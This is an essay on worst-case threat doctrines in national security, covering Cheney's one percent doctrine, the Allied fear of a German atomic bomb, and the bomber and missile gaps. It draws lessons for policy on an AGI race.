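# Worst-case threat doctrines in national security and their lessons for AI race policy

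## What a worst-case threat doctrine is

A worst-case threat doctrine is a rule that policy should rest on the most dangerous plausible reading of a threat, whatever its probability. The best-known version comes from Dick Cheney, then US vice president. In November 2001 he told a White House meeting that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the government had to treat that chance "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence". The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remarks in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same name.

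The occasion was a briefing by George Tenet, the director of the CIA. Intelligence reports suggested that Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist around a campfire in Kandahar, Afghanistan, some weeks before the attacks. Jeremy Waldron, in the London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2008), identifies the scientist as Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a founding member of a group called Umma Tameer-e-Nau. The worry had some basis, because a Libyan informant had told the CIA that this group once offered Libya help with nuclear weapons. Cheney's advisers could only guess whether the group had made al-Qaeda the same offer, but under his formula the government could act without finding out. Suskind writes in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the rule separates analysis from action and makes "mere suspicion" the standard. The same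 reasoning later figured in the decision to invade Iraq.

### Planning, estimating and acting

Cheney's rule is about how to act, but people often confuse it with planning for a bad case and with basing estimates of a rival on the most it could build.

Worst-case planning means preparing for a bad outcome without assuming that it is true or likely. In 2001 an exercise called Dark Winter walked American policymakers through a smallpox attack. It exposed a lack of spare capacity in hospitals and conflicts between state and federal authorities, and nobody had to believe that such an attack was coming in order to learn from it. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, call this "possibilistic" thinking, which concentrates on how bad an event would be and leaves aside how likely it is. They think it suits cases where the odds are unknown, or so low that officials round them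 down to zero. (Before September 11 the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration had warnings about aircraft as weapons, and did not act on them because they found the plot highly unlikely.)

But even planning can do damage. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that in 1960, 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to begin. Planning around that scenario encouraged hair-trigger alert and rapid decision-making, which made accidental or malicious use of the weapons more likely.

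Estimating a rival's arsenal by the most it could build is a different sort of error, because it affects the evidence itself. Analysts who cannot see the arsenal work out what the rival's factories could produce, and their superiors then receive that figure as what the rival has or soon will have. The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s grew partly out of such figures. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) cites an explanation from the retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom. He wrote that after Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, analysts working in a culture of blame learned that bleak assessments were safe. An analyst is a hero if a bleak assessment proves right, and people are too relieved to complain if it proves wrong.

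In the United States the formal product of this work is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with any dissents. Estimates can contain warnings of real dangers, such as a 1995 NIE's warning that Islamist terrorists might use civil aviation to attack landmarks such as Wall Street and the White House. They can also go wrong through mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks, plans or builds as one's own side would. Threat inflation, presenting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports, can happen inside an estimate or afterwards, when politicians describe it to the public, and does not require bad faith. John Mueller, whose book on terrorism is the subject of The New Republic's *Overblown*, argues that a "terrorism industry" with politicians at its centre profits from public attention to the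 danger, but he does not question the sincerity of President Bush's concern.

A worst-case assumption becomes a doctrine when a government acts as if the bad case were true. The government may respond with sanctions, surveillance or a crash weapons programme, but the hardest cases involve force, and the law treats pre-emptive and preventive attacks very differently. A pre-emptive attack is an attack on a rival believed to be about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it might use later. Daniel Webster, as US secretary of state in the nineteenth century, accepted anticipatory self-defence only where the need was "instant, overwhelming and leaving no choice of means", and a United Nations panel concluded in 2004 that a state wanting to strike at a danger that is not imminent should take its evidence to the Security Council. The Bush administration's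 National Security Strategy of September 2002 blurred this distinction by using the word "preemptively" for preventive action, against threats "before they are fully formed". Stern and Wiener point out that preventive war is also more likely than pre-emptive war to target a threat that does not exist.

### The arithmetic of a small chance

Acting on an uncertain threat pays, in the simplest model, when

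probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of acting.

In an invented example, a threat would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and an action costing 20 units would remove half the risk. If the threat has a 1% probability, the action's expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, a quarter of its cost. Treating the threat as certain raises the benefit to 500, or 25 times the cost. The action breaks even at a probability of 4%. Above that, acting is justified under both Cheney's rule and the ordinary calculation, so the rule changes whether to act only for threats with probabilities between 1% and 4%. The rule also changes how much a government will pay, because a government that treats the threat as certain would accept any cost up to 500, a hundred times what a 1% probability supports.

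Forceful actions usually carry some risk of causing a disaster themselves. Suppose this one has a 2% chance of causing the loss it was meant to prevent. That adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which raises the total to 40 and doubles the break-even probability to 8%.

Larger stakes strengthen the case for acting only if the action removes more risk than it creates. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000. Reducing a one percent chance of that loss by half a percentage point is worth 5,000, so a safe action is well worth its cost of 20. But if the action has that 2% chance of causing the same loss, it adds an expected loss of 20,000, and acting looks worse than it did with the smaller loss. Once the stakes are high enough, the ordinary cost hardly matters compared with the risk removed (half a percentage point here) and the risk created (two points).

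All this assumes that somebody can supply a probability. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) separates risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and allows that under uncertainty people "might do well to focus on the worst case". He means following the maximin rule, which favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This concession to worst-case thinking is important where intelligence is thin. But it gives Cheney's rule limited support, because maximin compares the worst outcome of every option, and the worst outcome of a preventive war is also very bad.

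### The case for acting early

A small chance of catastrophe can be worth a great deal of money and trouble to avert. Stern and Wiener, critics of the Bush strategy, illustrate this with a hypothetical attack that has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would kill 500,000 people, for an expected toll of 5,000 deaths a year. They would add a "catastrophe premium" because people seem to mind one mass disaster more than the same number of deaths scattered over time. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) agrees that, on reasonable assumptions, reducing the risk of terrorist attacks is worth a high cost even when the probability of harm is relatively low. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, he went further and defended precautions against worst cases as such, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses,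 and partly because politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later.

Proof of a hidden weapons programme may also come too late. It may arrive only when the weapon works, or when someone uses it, and by then the easier options have gone. Bush made this argument in 2002, when he said that the final proof might be "a mushroom cloud". Cold War deterrence relied on threatening retaliation, which does little against a suicide attacker with no territory to lose.

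The historical record gives this some weight. A policy can fail by judging a threat real when it is not (a false alarm) or by failing to see a real one (a missed threat). Stern and Wiener reproduce a list of missed or underrated weapons programmes, with a comment from the political scientist Peter Feaver that each turned out to be more advanced than the intelligence agencies had thought. Its eleven entries include the Soviet Union in 1949, China in 1964, India in 1974, and Iran and Libya in 2003. The list shows that agencies do not always exaggerate threats, but because it contains only underestimates, it cannot show how often they err in each direction.

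Where the defence runs out, it seems to me fair to say of Cheney's formula, is at the word "certainty".

 

These arguments are all reasons to multiply a small probability by a very large loss and take the product seriously, but not to treat a one percent chance as a certainty. Officials who rounded a small chance down to zero before September 11 made a grave mistake, and rounding the next small chance up to certainty is the same kind of mistake.

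### The case against

Sunstein argues that the rounding up feels natural because of what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, roughly in line with the expected losses. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance.

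In his own test, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer by 173% with a plain description of the cancer and by 81% with a gruesome one. The difference was not statistically significant, so the shock experiment is stronger evidence. The students were also individuals answering hypothetical questions, whereas a government has analysts to estimate the odds. But under Cheney's formula, officials set the analysts' estimates aside, which makes a known bias part of their procedure. Political incentives have a similar effect. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an "action bias", a tendency to overreact to unlikely dangers that is strongest when the people responding can expect credit for it.

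A government that treats every small chance as certain also cannot rank the threats it faces. Waldron's example is steganography, which means hiding messages inside other data, such as the pixels of a photograph. American authorities suspected that al-Qaeda was passing target coordinates this way, and at various times in 2003 they sent large numbers of soldiers to Grand Central Station in New York, but the suspected messages came to nothing.

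Sunstein's other objection is that precautions create risks of their own. He developed it against the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental and health regulation that lack of proof is no excuse for inaction against serious harm. He considers weak versions sensible, but *Precautions & nature* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that a strong version "condemns the very steps that it requires". With the invented numbers above, acting is worth 500 if the 1% threat counts as certain. But if the 2% chance that acting itself causes the loss also counts as certain, the loss from acting exceeds 1,000, and the rule forbids the action it required. The rule gives clear guidance only to someone who applies it to the enemy's conduct and not to their own.

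Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush strategy of 2002 applied the precautionary principle to war. Besides the general objection to the principle, they raise one that matters more in security than in most environmental regulation, which is that the source of the danger reacts. If a state hardens one target, terrorists move to another. Israel stopped demolishing the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives after its analysts found that the practice inspired more terrorism. States face a corresponding problem with each other, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. A worst-case doctrine is especially prone to this problem, because a state that follows it will see a rival's defensive response as confirmation of its original fear, and a rival with the same doctrine will read the first state's precautions in the same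 way.

Stern and Wiener conclude from this that a government should judge a particular action by its expected result, compared with the alternatives. That takes more than deciding whether the danger is real, which is where public debate tends to focus. Acting against a real danger may bring costs or new risks that outweigh the risk it removes, and a cheap and effective enough response may be justified even when the danger is uncertain. The White House already required this kind of analysis for health and environmental rules in 2006. Stern and Wiener found that it appeared to be missing or underdeveloped for counterterrorism and national security, and urged the government to set up a review there too.

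## 1939 to 1945: the race against a German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable when the race began, but Germany never attempted a bomb on an industrial scale. An American intelligence mission discovered this in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, continued even after assuming the worst had stopped making sense.

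### Why Germany seemed to be ahead

Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann, a team from Hahn's institute in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists quickly saw that this chain reaction might drive a bomb. In the summer of 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge wrote about the military implications in a scientific journal and then in a widely read newspaper. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, toured American universities that summer, turned down every job offer and returned to Germany.

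Through conquest, Germany gained much of what its scientists lacked, including the uranium mine at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia, probably hundreds of tons of Congolese ore in Belgium, and the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in Norway, the only large source of heavy water in Europe. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons enough to make a chain reaction in natural uranium possible. Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty* that each of these gains was a fair cause for anxiety and that together they brought American scientists close to panic.

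There was much less direct evidence of a bomb project. On 1 June 1942 the physicist Leo Szilard passed on a story that the Germans had a chain reaction running. He had heard it from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist. Six weeks later Arthur Compton, who then led the American bomb research, cited "apparently reliable information" to the same effect and warned that radioactive bombs might fall within months. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

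Estimates of Germany's timetable came mostly from American experience. The chemist Harold Urey thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans were less efficient than the Americans. He assumed they had a one-year head start, estimated that a uranium separation plant would take two years to build, and concluded that they would have one by the summer of 1943. Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due.

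This was mirror imaging, and it made Germany look more dangerous as American research progressed. In the first half of 1942 American scientists found that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought and would be about three times as powerful, so they worried more about a German one. Failed searches did not reassure them. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had the German electricity supply examined for signs of a secret uranium plant. The search found nothing unusual, but this did not rule out a plant, because the existing grid could have powered one. In December 1942 Bush reported to the political leadership that "almost no real information is available" and that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

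Even so, there was a good case for starting the race without treating a one percent chance as a certainty. The best-informed people thought a German project was likely, a Nazi monopoly would have been appalling, and nobody had found a less expensive way to guard against it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article mostly about the dangers of mistaken races, concludes that the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942. It puts the cost at 0.4 percent of American output in 1944. By the arithmetic of the previous section, that was worth spending even if the chance of a German bomb was modest.

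### What Germany was doing

The Allied scientists were right about Germany's early research. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, finds that it ran almost exactly in parallel with British and American work until the end of 1941. The army's ordnance office, which ran the project, then reviewed it. A report of some 150 pages recommended building a reactor and producing bomb material on an industrial scale. Germany's military position was urgent, key materials were scarce and a bomb was a distant prospect, so the office refused, and it never reopened the question.

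Many accounts, including the Bulletin article, place this decision in June 1942 and credit it to Hitler or to his armaments minister, Albert Speer. Walker dates it more than six months before the June meeting with Speer. He thinks Heisenberg promoted the June 1942 version after the war because it gave him a larger role and supported the suggestion that German physicists had held back on moral grounds.

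The remaining German program was small. The New York Review of Books puts it at about one hundred scientists, whereas the Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) estimates the German nuclear budget at 10 million marks. Germany spent 2 billion marks, two hundred times as much, on the V-2 rocket.

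Historians still argue over whether the German work counts as a failed attempt at a bomb. Walker calls it a weapons programme and says that the scientists knew what they were doing. Popp and his co-authors answer that a bomb programme "was never started", because nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done in Britain in a few days in 1940. The disagreement matters much less for judging the race than for judging the scientists, because both sides accept that Germany made no industrial effort. Popp and his co-authors also allow that a determined programme begun by mid-1940 might just have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944. The Allies were therefore guarding against something that could have happened, but they were mistaken about what Germany had chosen to do.

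German scientists made the opposite mistake. They assumed that nobody could finish a bomb during the war and failed to notice that the United States was building one. When the British told a group of interned German physicists about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first denied that the weapon had anything to do with atoms. According to the transcripts in Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), he suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

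### The attacks on Norwegian heavy water

In April or May 1942, the British decided to stop heavy water production at Vemork. They knew that Germany had ordered more heavy water, but not what it was for. In *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes reviews the four operations that followed.

The first began on 19 November 1942, when two bombers left Scotland towing gliders with 34 British soldiers aboard. Bad weather kept them from the landing site, and both gliders and one of the bombers crashed. The Germans killed the survivors, which brought the dead to 41.

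Nine Norwegians succeeded in sabotaging the heavy water plant on the night of 27 to 28 February 1943. Some had waited on the mountain plateau since October, and the rest parachuted in and lost days to snowstorms. Local contacts suggested slipping in among the shift workers on the guarded suspension bridge. Joachim Rønneberg, the leader, expected the Germans to shoot any Norwegians who saw the sentries die, so he chose to climb through the gorge instead. His men also wore uniform to prevent reprisals. Two of them crawled through a cable tunnel into the cellar and laid charges on the 18 cells that made the concentrated heavy water. The explosion destroyed the cells and about 500 kilograms of heavy water. Nobody died, and production stopped for about five months.

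When production restarted, the Americans pressed for bombing. On 16 November 1943, 173 bombers attacked Vemork and the nearby town of Rjukan. They did little damage to the equipment in the cellar, but one bomb hit a shelter. Grimnes counts 21 Norwegian dead, while the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's *Four high-risk operations* gives 22 and says many were women and children. Nobody had consulted the Norwegian government in London. But the raid persuaded the Germans to end production and ship their stocks home. On 20 February 1944 three saboteurs sank the ferry carrying most of the heavy water across Lake Tinnsjø, killing 14 Norwegian civilians and four German soldiers.

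In all, 80 or 81 people died in the operations. Jomar Brun, who had worked at the plant, calculated that Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water and might have had twice that without the operations. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the sabotage "may very well have prevented a German victory". Grimnes disagrees, and the dates support him, because Germany had given up on a bomb before the first glider took off. He thinks the shortage of heavy water, along with the project's low priority and Allied bombing, probably helped to stop the Germans from getting a reactor to work.

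Even the full five tons would not have led quickly to a bomb. The Manhattan Project's first heavy-water reactor used about 6.3 tons and ran at 0.3 megawatts, according to Popp and his co-authors. A reactor makes roughly 0.75 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so this one would have made about 0.23 grams a day and taken more than 70 years to produce the six kilograms needed for a bomb.

The first two operations were still defensible, because the British could not know how far the German programme had got when they launched them. The bombing and the sinking of the ferry are harder to defend. From the spring of 1943 the British were coming to believe that the Germans no longer expected to have a bomb in time for the war. Grimnes thinks the attacks continued because the Allies did not want to take any risk. They kept acting on the worst case even as they came to think it less likely,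 and those last two operations killed 35 or 36 Norwegian civilians. Grimnes calls the four attacks the first attempt to prevent nuclear proliferation by military action. States later used this approach against other nuclear programmes, and some strategists now propose using it against AI projects.

### What the Alsos mission found

In the summer of 1943 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, took control of American atomic intelligence. The main result was the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, an old friend of Heisenberg, led its scientific work.

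Documents from Rennes in France and Eindhoven in the Netherlands pointed to the university at Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several nuclear physicists. Alsos reached the city in November 1944. According to Big Think, Pash found the physicists disguised as medics and questioning them yielded nothing, so Goudsmit read their papers by candlelight. The papers included correspondence with Heisenberg. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that Goudsmit concluded the Germans had no bomb and were unlikely to get one soon. He was right, but Walker shows that he misunderstood the German science and wrongly believed the Germans had mistaken a runaway reactor for a bomb.

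There had been earlier signs that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that the British knew by the summer of 1942 that Vemork's heavy water was going to only two addresses, which suggested laboratory work, and that they failed to tell Washington. German physicists also kept publishing, and about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared during the war. Peierls read the early ones in Britain and found them reassuring, because people racing to build a bomb would hardly have had time to write them.

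None of these signs could prove that there was no project. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb, read a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind. He warned that the ignorance in it might be feigned. That caution was sensible for a single paper, but anyone who applies it to every reassuring sign can never be reassured. Alsos avoided this problem by capturing private papers that nobody had written for the Allies to read.

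### Why the project went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He described his departure in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the Nuclear Museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat was sure of the meaning but not the exact words. He had also begun to draw the opposite conclusion from Urey about the American experience, reasoning that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to build one first.

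Rotblat still stayed for some months because, as he explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, the Germans might have found a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned the project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

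Others had joined for the same reason and stayed. Rotblat's colleagues most often told him that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Popp and his co-authors add that by 1944 the project had grown too large and costly to stop.

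Starting a race because a rival may be ahead can be right even if the rival turns out not to be racing. But the justification lasts only while the rival may still be ahead, and by late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not. That called for a new decision about whether to continue, how fast and for what use. Secrecy made such a review harder, since the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The "Manhattan Project" recently proposed for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, would need some way to reopen the decision if the rival proved to be behind.

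A review might well have ended in a decision to continue. The war with Japan was still going on, and the first full-scale plutonium reactor had started up in September 1944, so finishing the project would cost far less than starting it had. But the war with Japan didn't justify racing to build the bomb, even if it was a reason to have one. Houghton notes that American intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic threat because it seemed to lack the uranium, the industry and enough physicists. Using the bomb to end a war was also a different purpose from deterring Hitler, and it needed its own justification.

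The expected rivalry with Moscow was a stronger reason to want the bomb, but building it quickly had a drawback there too. According to the Bulletin article, without the American sprint the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets and built its own bomb so quickly. The United States also let much of its wartime atomic intelligence organisation lapse, and the consensus among its experts was that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, four years after the first Soviet test actually took place in 1949.

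## 1955 to 1961: the bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States. When the bombers failed to appear, the agencies forecast a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) instead. Politicians and journalists called these leads the bomber gap and the missile gap, and both were false alarms. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four.

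### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range jet bomber, flying past in three formations. Air Force Intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how analysts went from that count to predicting a fleet of hundreds. They worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from wartime German aerial photographs. They then assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its output would climb as output did in American aircraft plants, and that the Soviets would build a second factory. In the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. American studies of what the Soviets would want to destroy had also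 produced a figure of about 500 bombers, which made the prediction seem right.

Ed Proctor, who ran a group of economic analysts at the CIA, found the flaw in the Air Force forecast. His staff were used to reading serial numbers on Soviet goods and did the same with the numbers on the Bisons' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, while the forecast required batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

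By August 1960 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 135 heavy bombers in all, including tankers (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*). The historian Timothy Naftali, on a panel in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, says that the Soviets fooled the attachés in 1955 by flying the same aircraft in a loop. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this. The Soviets may simply have flown every Bison they had.

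### Sputnik, the Gaither Report and Khrushchev's boasts

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik. These events ended the argument about bombers, but analysts did not have to reconsider Soviet aims because they could now say that Moscow was still seeking the means to destroy American forces and had switched to missiles. In November the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that Air Force Intelligence had kept the old number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

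Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who worked on the estimates, gave a more sympathetic account in a 1968 internal review, which is part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He pointed to the Soviets' progress with shorter-range missiles, the impression Sputnik made, and the lack of American missile experience with which the agencies could compare the evidence. The two accounts are compatible, because analysts had good reasons to expect Soviet ICBMs but very little evidence of their number.

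The number mattered because Strategic Air Command (SAC), which would have carried out most of any American retaliation, kept its bombers on a limited number of bases. The agencies estimated that about 100 ICBMs could destroy nearly all of them. President Eisenhower had asked a panel under Rowan Gaither for a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians, as Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The panel's secret report, finished in November 1957, warned of a coming year of maximum danger, when a surprise attack might leave the United States unable to hit back in strength. The report's contents soon reached the press.

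Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs was under way. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev may also have been able to check how well the bluff was working. According to the historian John Prados, Soviet intelligence had recruited an American colonel on the Joint Chiefs' staff who had access to the NIEs.

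### The estimates

The table shows the forecasts from the peak of the alarm to its end. The February 1960 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the August 1960 figures from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The other rows come from Stoertz's review and from Bird and Bird. The figures for 1957 and 1958 are for operational missiles that the Soviets could have. Later figures are for launchers, or missiles on launchers, that the agencies thought the Soviets probably would have.

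| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agreed estimate | 500, possibly by mid-1960 | no figure |
| 1958 | Agreed estimate | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | no figure |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | Agreed range | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Army and Navy | about 140 | no separate figure |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | CIA | 150 | 400 |
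| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | Main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | Main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | CIA history | 4 | 91 |

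The four launchers were at Plesetsk in northern Russia, the only operational site for the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6. The agencies' September 1961 estimate of current strength was still too high, but the actual mid-1963 figure of 91 fell within the range they had forecast.

### How analysts arrived at the numbers

An annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), sets out the arithmetic for missile production at one large factory. Analysts had not found the factory, but they thought that production had begun in early 1959 and would take about 18 months to reach a peak rate of 10 to 15 missiles a month. A steady climb to that rate would yield 90 to 135 missiles, and a further year at the peak would add 120 to 180. The total of 210 to 315 is close to the analysts' own figure of 200 to 300 by mid-1961.

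By then they no longer assumed that the Soviets had used all this capacity. Earlier forecasts had relied much more on that assumption. In February 1960 the agreed range ran from the output of one plant to the output of two.

In their February 1960 estimate, the agencies also calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging SAC's bases. Most agencies doubted that the Soviets would run a crash programme to build that many, because surviving American bombers and submarines could still retaliate. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that the Soviets sought "decisive military superiority", and he forecast a much larger force for 1963. None of the agencies had much evidence about deployment, so their forecasts depended heavily on their beliefs about Soviet intentions.

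Estimates of Soviet missiles depended heavily on analysts' assumptions. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but started from different assumptions, and their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. However, for most of the period they did relatively poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that threatened Britain itself, so their success with ICBMs is weak evidence that they had a better method.

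The American analysts' hardest problem was how to interpret missing evidence. In August 1960 they could not positively identify any operational launch sites. They reasoned, as Stoertz puts it, that an absence of firm evidence of deployment did not mean an absence of deployment. They were right, since American aircraft had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

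He had the stronger argument, because a large programme should have been hard to hide. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, used American experience to estimate that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast timetable would require numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. If, for illustration, a programme of that size had an 80% chance of leaving signs that American intelligence would notice, finding none would cut the odds that it existed to a fifth of what they had been. That is a large change, though not proof that the programme didn't exist, and the intelligence estimates changed much more slowly.

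In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM, complained to CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency was undercounting Soviet missile tests. It had counted six. Lanphier knew that Convair needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile reliable, so he correctly saw that six tests were too few for the forecast Soviet force of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. But he trusted the forecast and concluded that the count was wrong. An interagency committee found nothing to support him, and over the following months Dulles and his staff came to accept that the forecast was wrong.

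In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts drew a similar conclusion. They had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 tests in all by July, but learned there had been 25. They decided that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962.

None of the agencies knew that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of SS-6s and wait for a better missile. The SS-6 worked well and later launched Soviet spacecraft, but it was hard to use as a weapon because it was enormous, depended on railways and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Analysts knew about most of these drawbacks and still took the continued tests as a sign that the Soviets meant to deploy it widely. Soviet factories could probably have built hundreds, but analysts could not infer from that capacity what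 the leaders had chosen to do with it. The same difficulty arises with the claim that China is racing to build AGI.

### Agency interests and the 1960 election

The Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missile strength, because a large Soviet force was a good argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. Intelligence staff at its Strategic Air Command gave briefings suggesting that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a similar interest in low estimates.

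Knowing who benefits from an estimate does not show whether it is right. The Army and Navy figures of August 1960 were the closest to the truth, but Kaplan reports that few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious. The Navy also had a poor record, since its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. The CIA had an interest too, because it was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which had belonged to the armed services.

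Restricted access to the estimates made matters worse. After 1958 RAND no longer received the NIEs and had to rely on Air Force figures. Its strategists tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which seemed cautious next to a forecast of 500. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who would later argue that American forecasts had usually been too low, published "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an influential article on how exposed SAC was. The article argued that deterrence depended on how much of a force would survive a first strike, not on how missile totals compared. This reasoning was sound, but the urgency of his warning still depended on how many missiles the Soviets would have.

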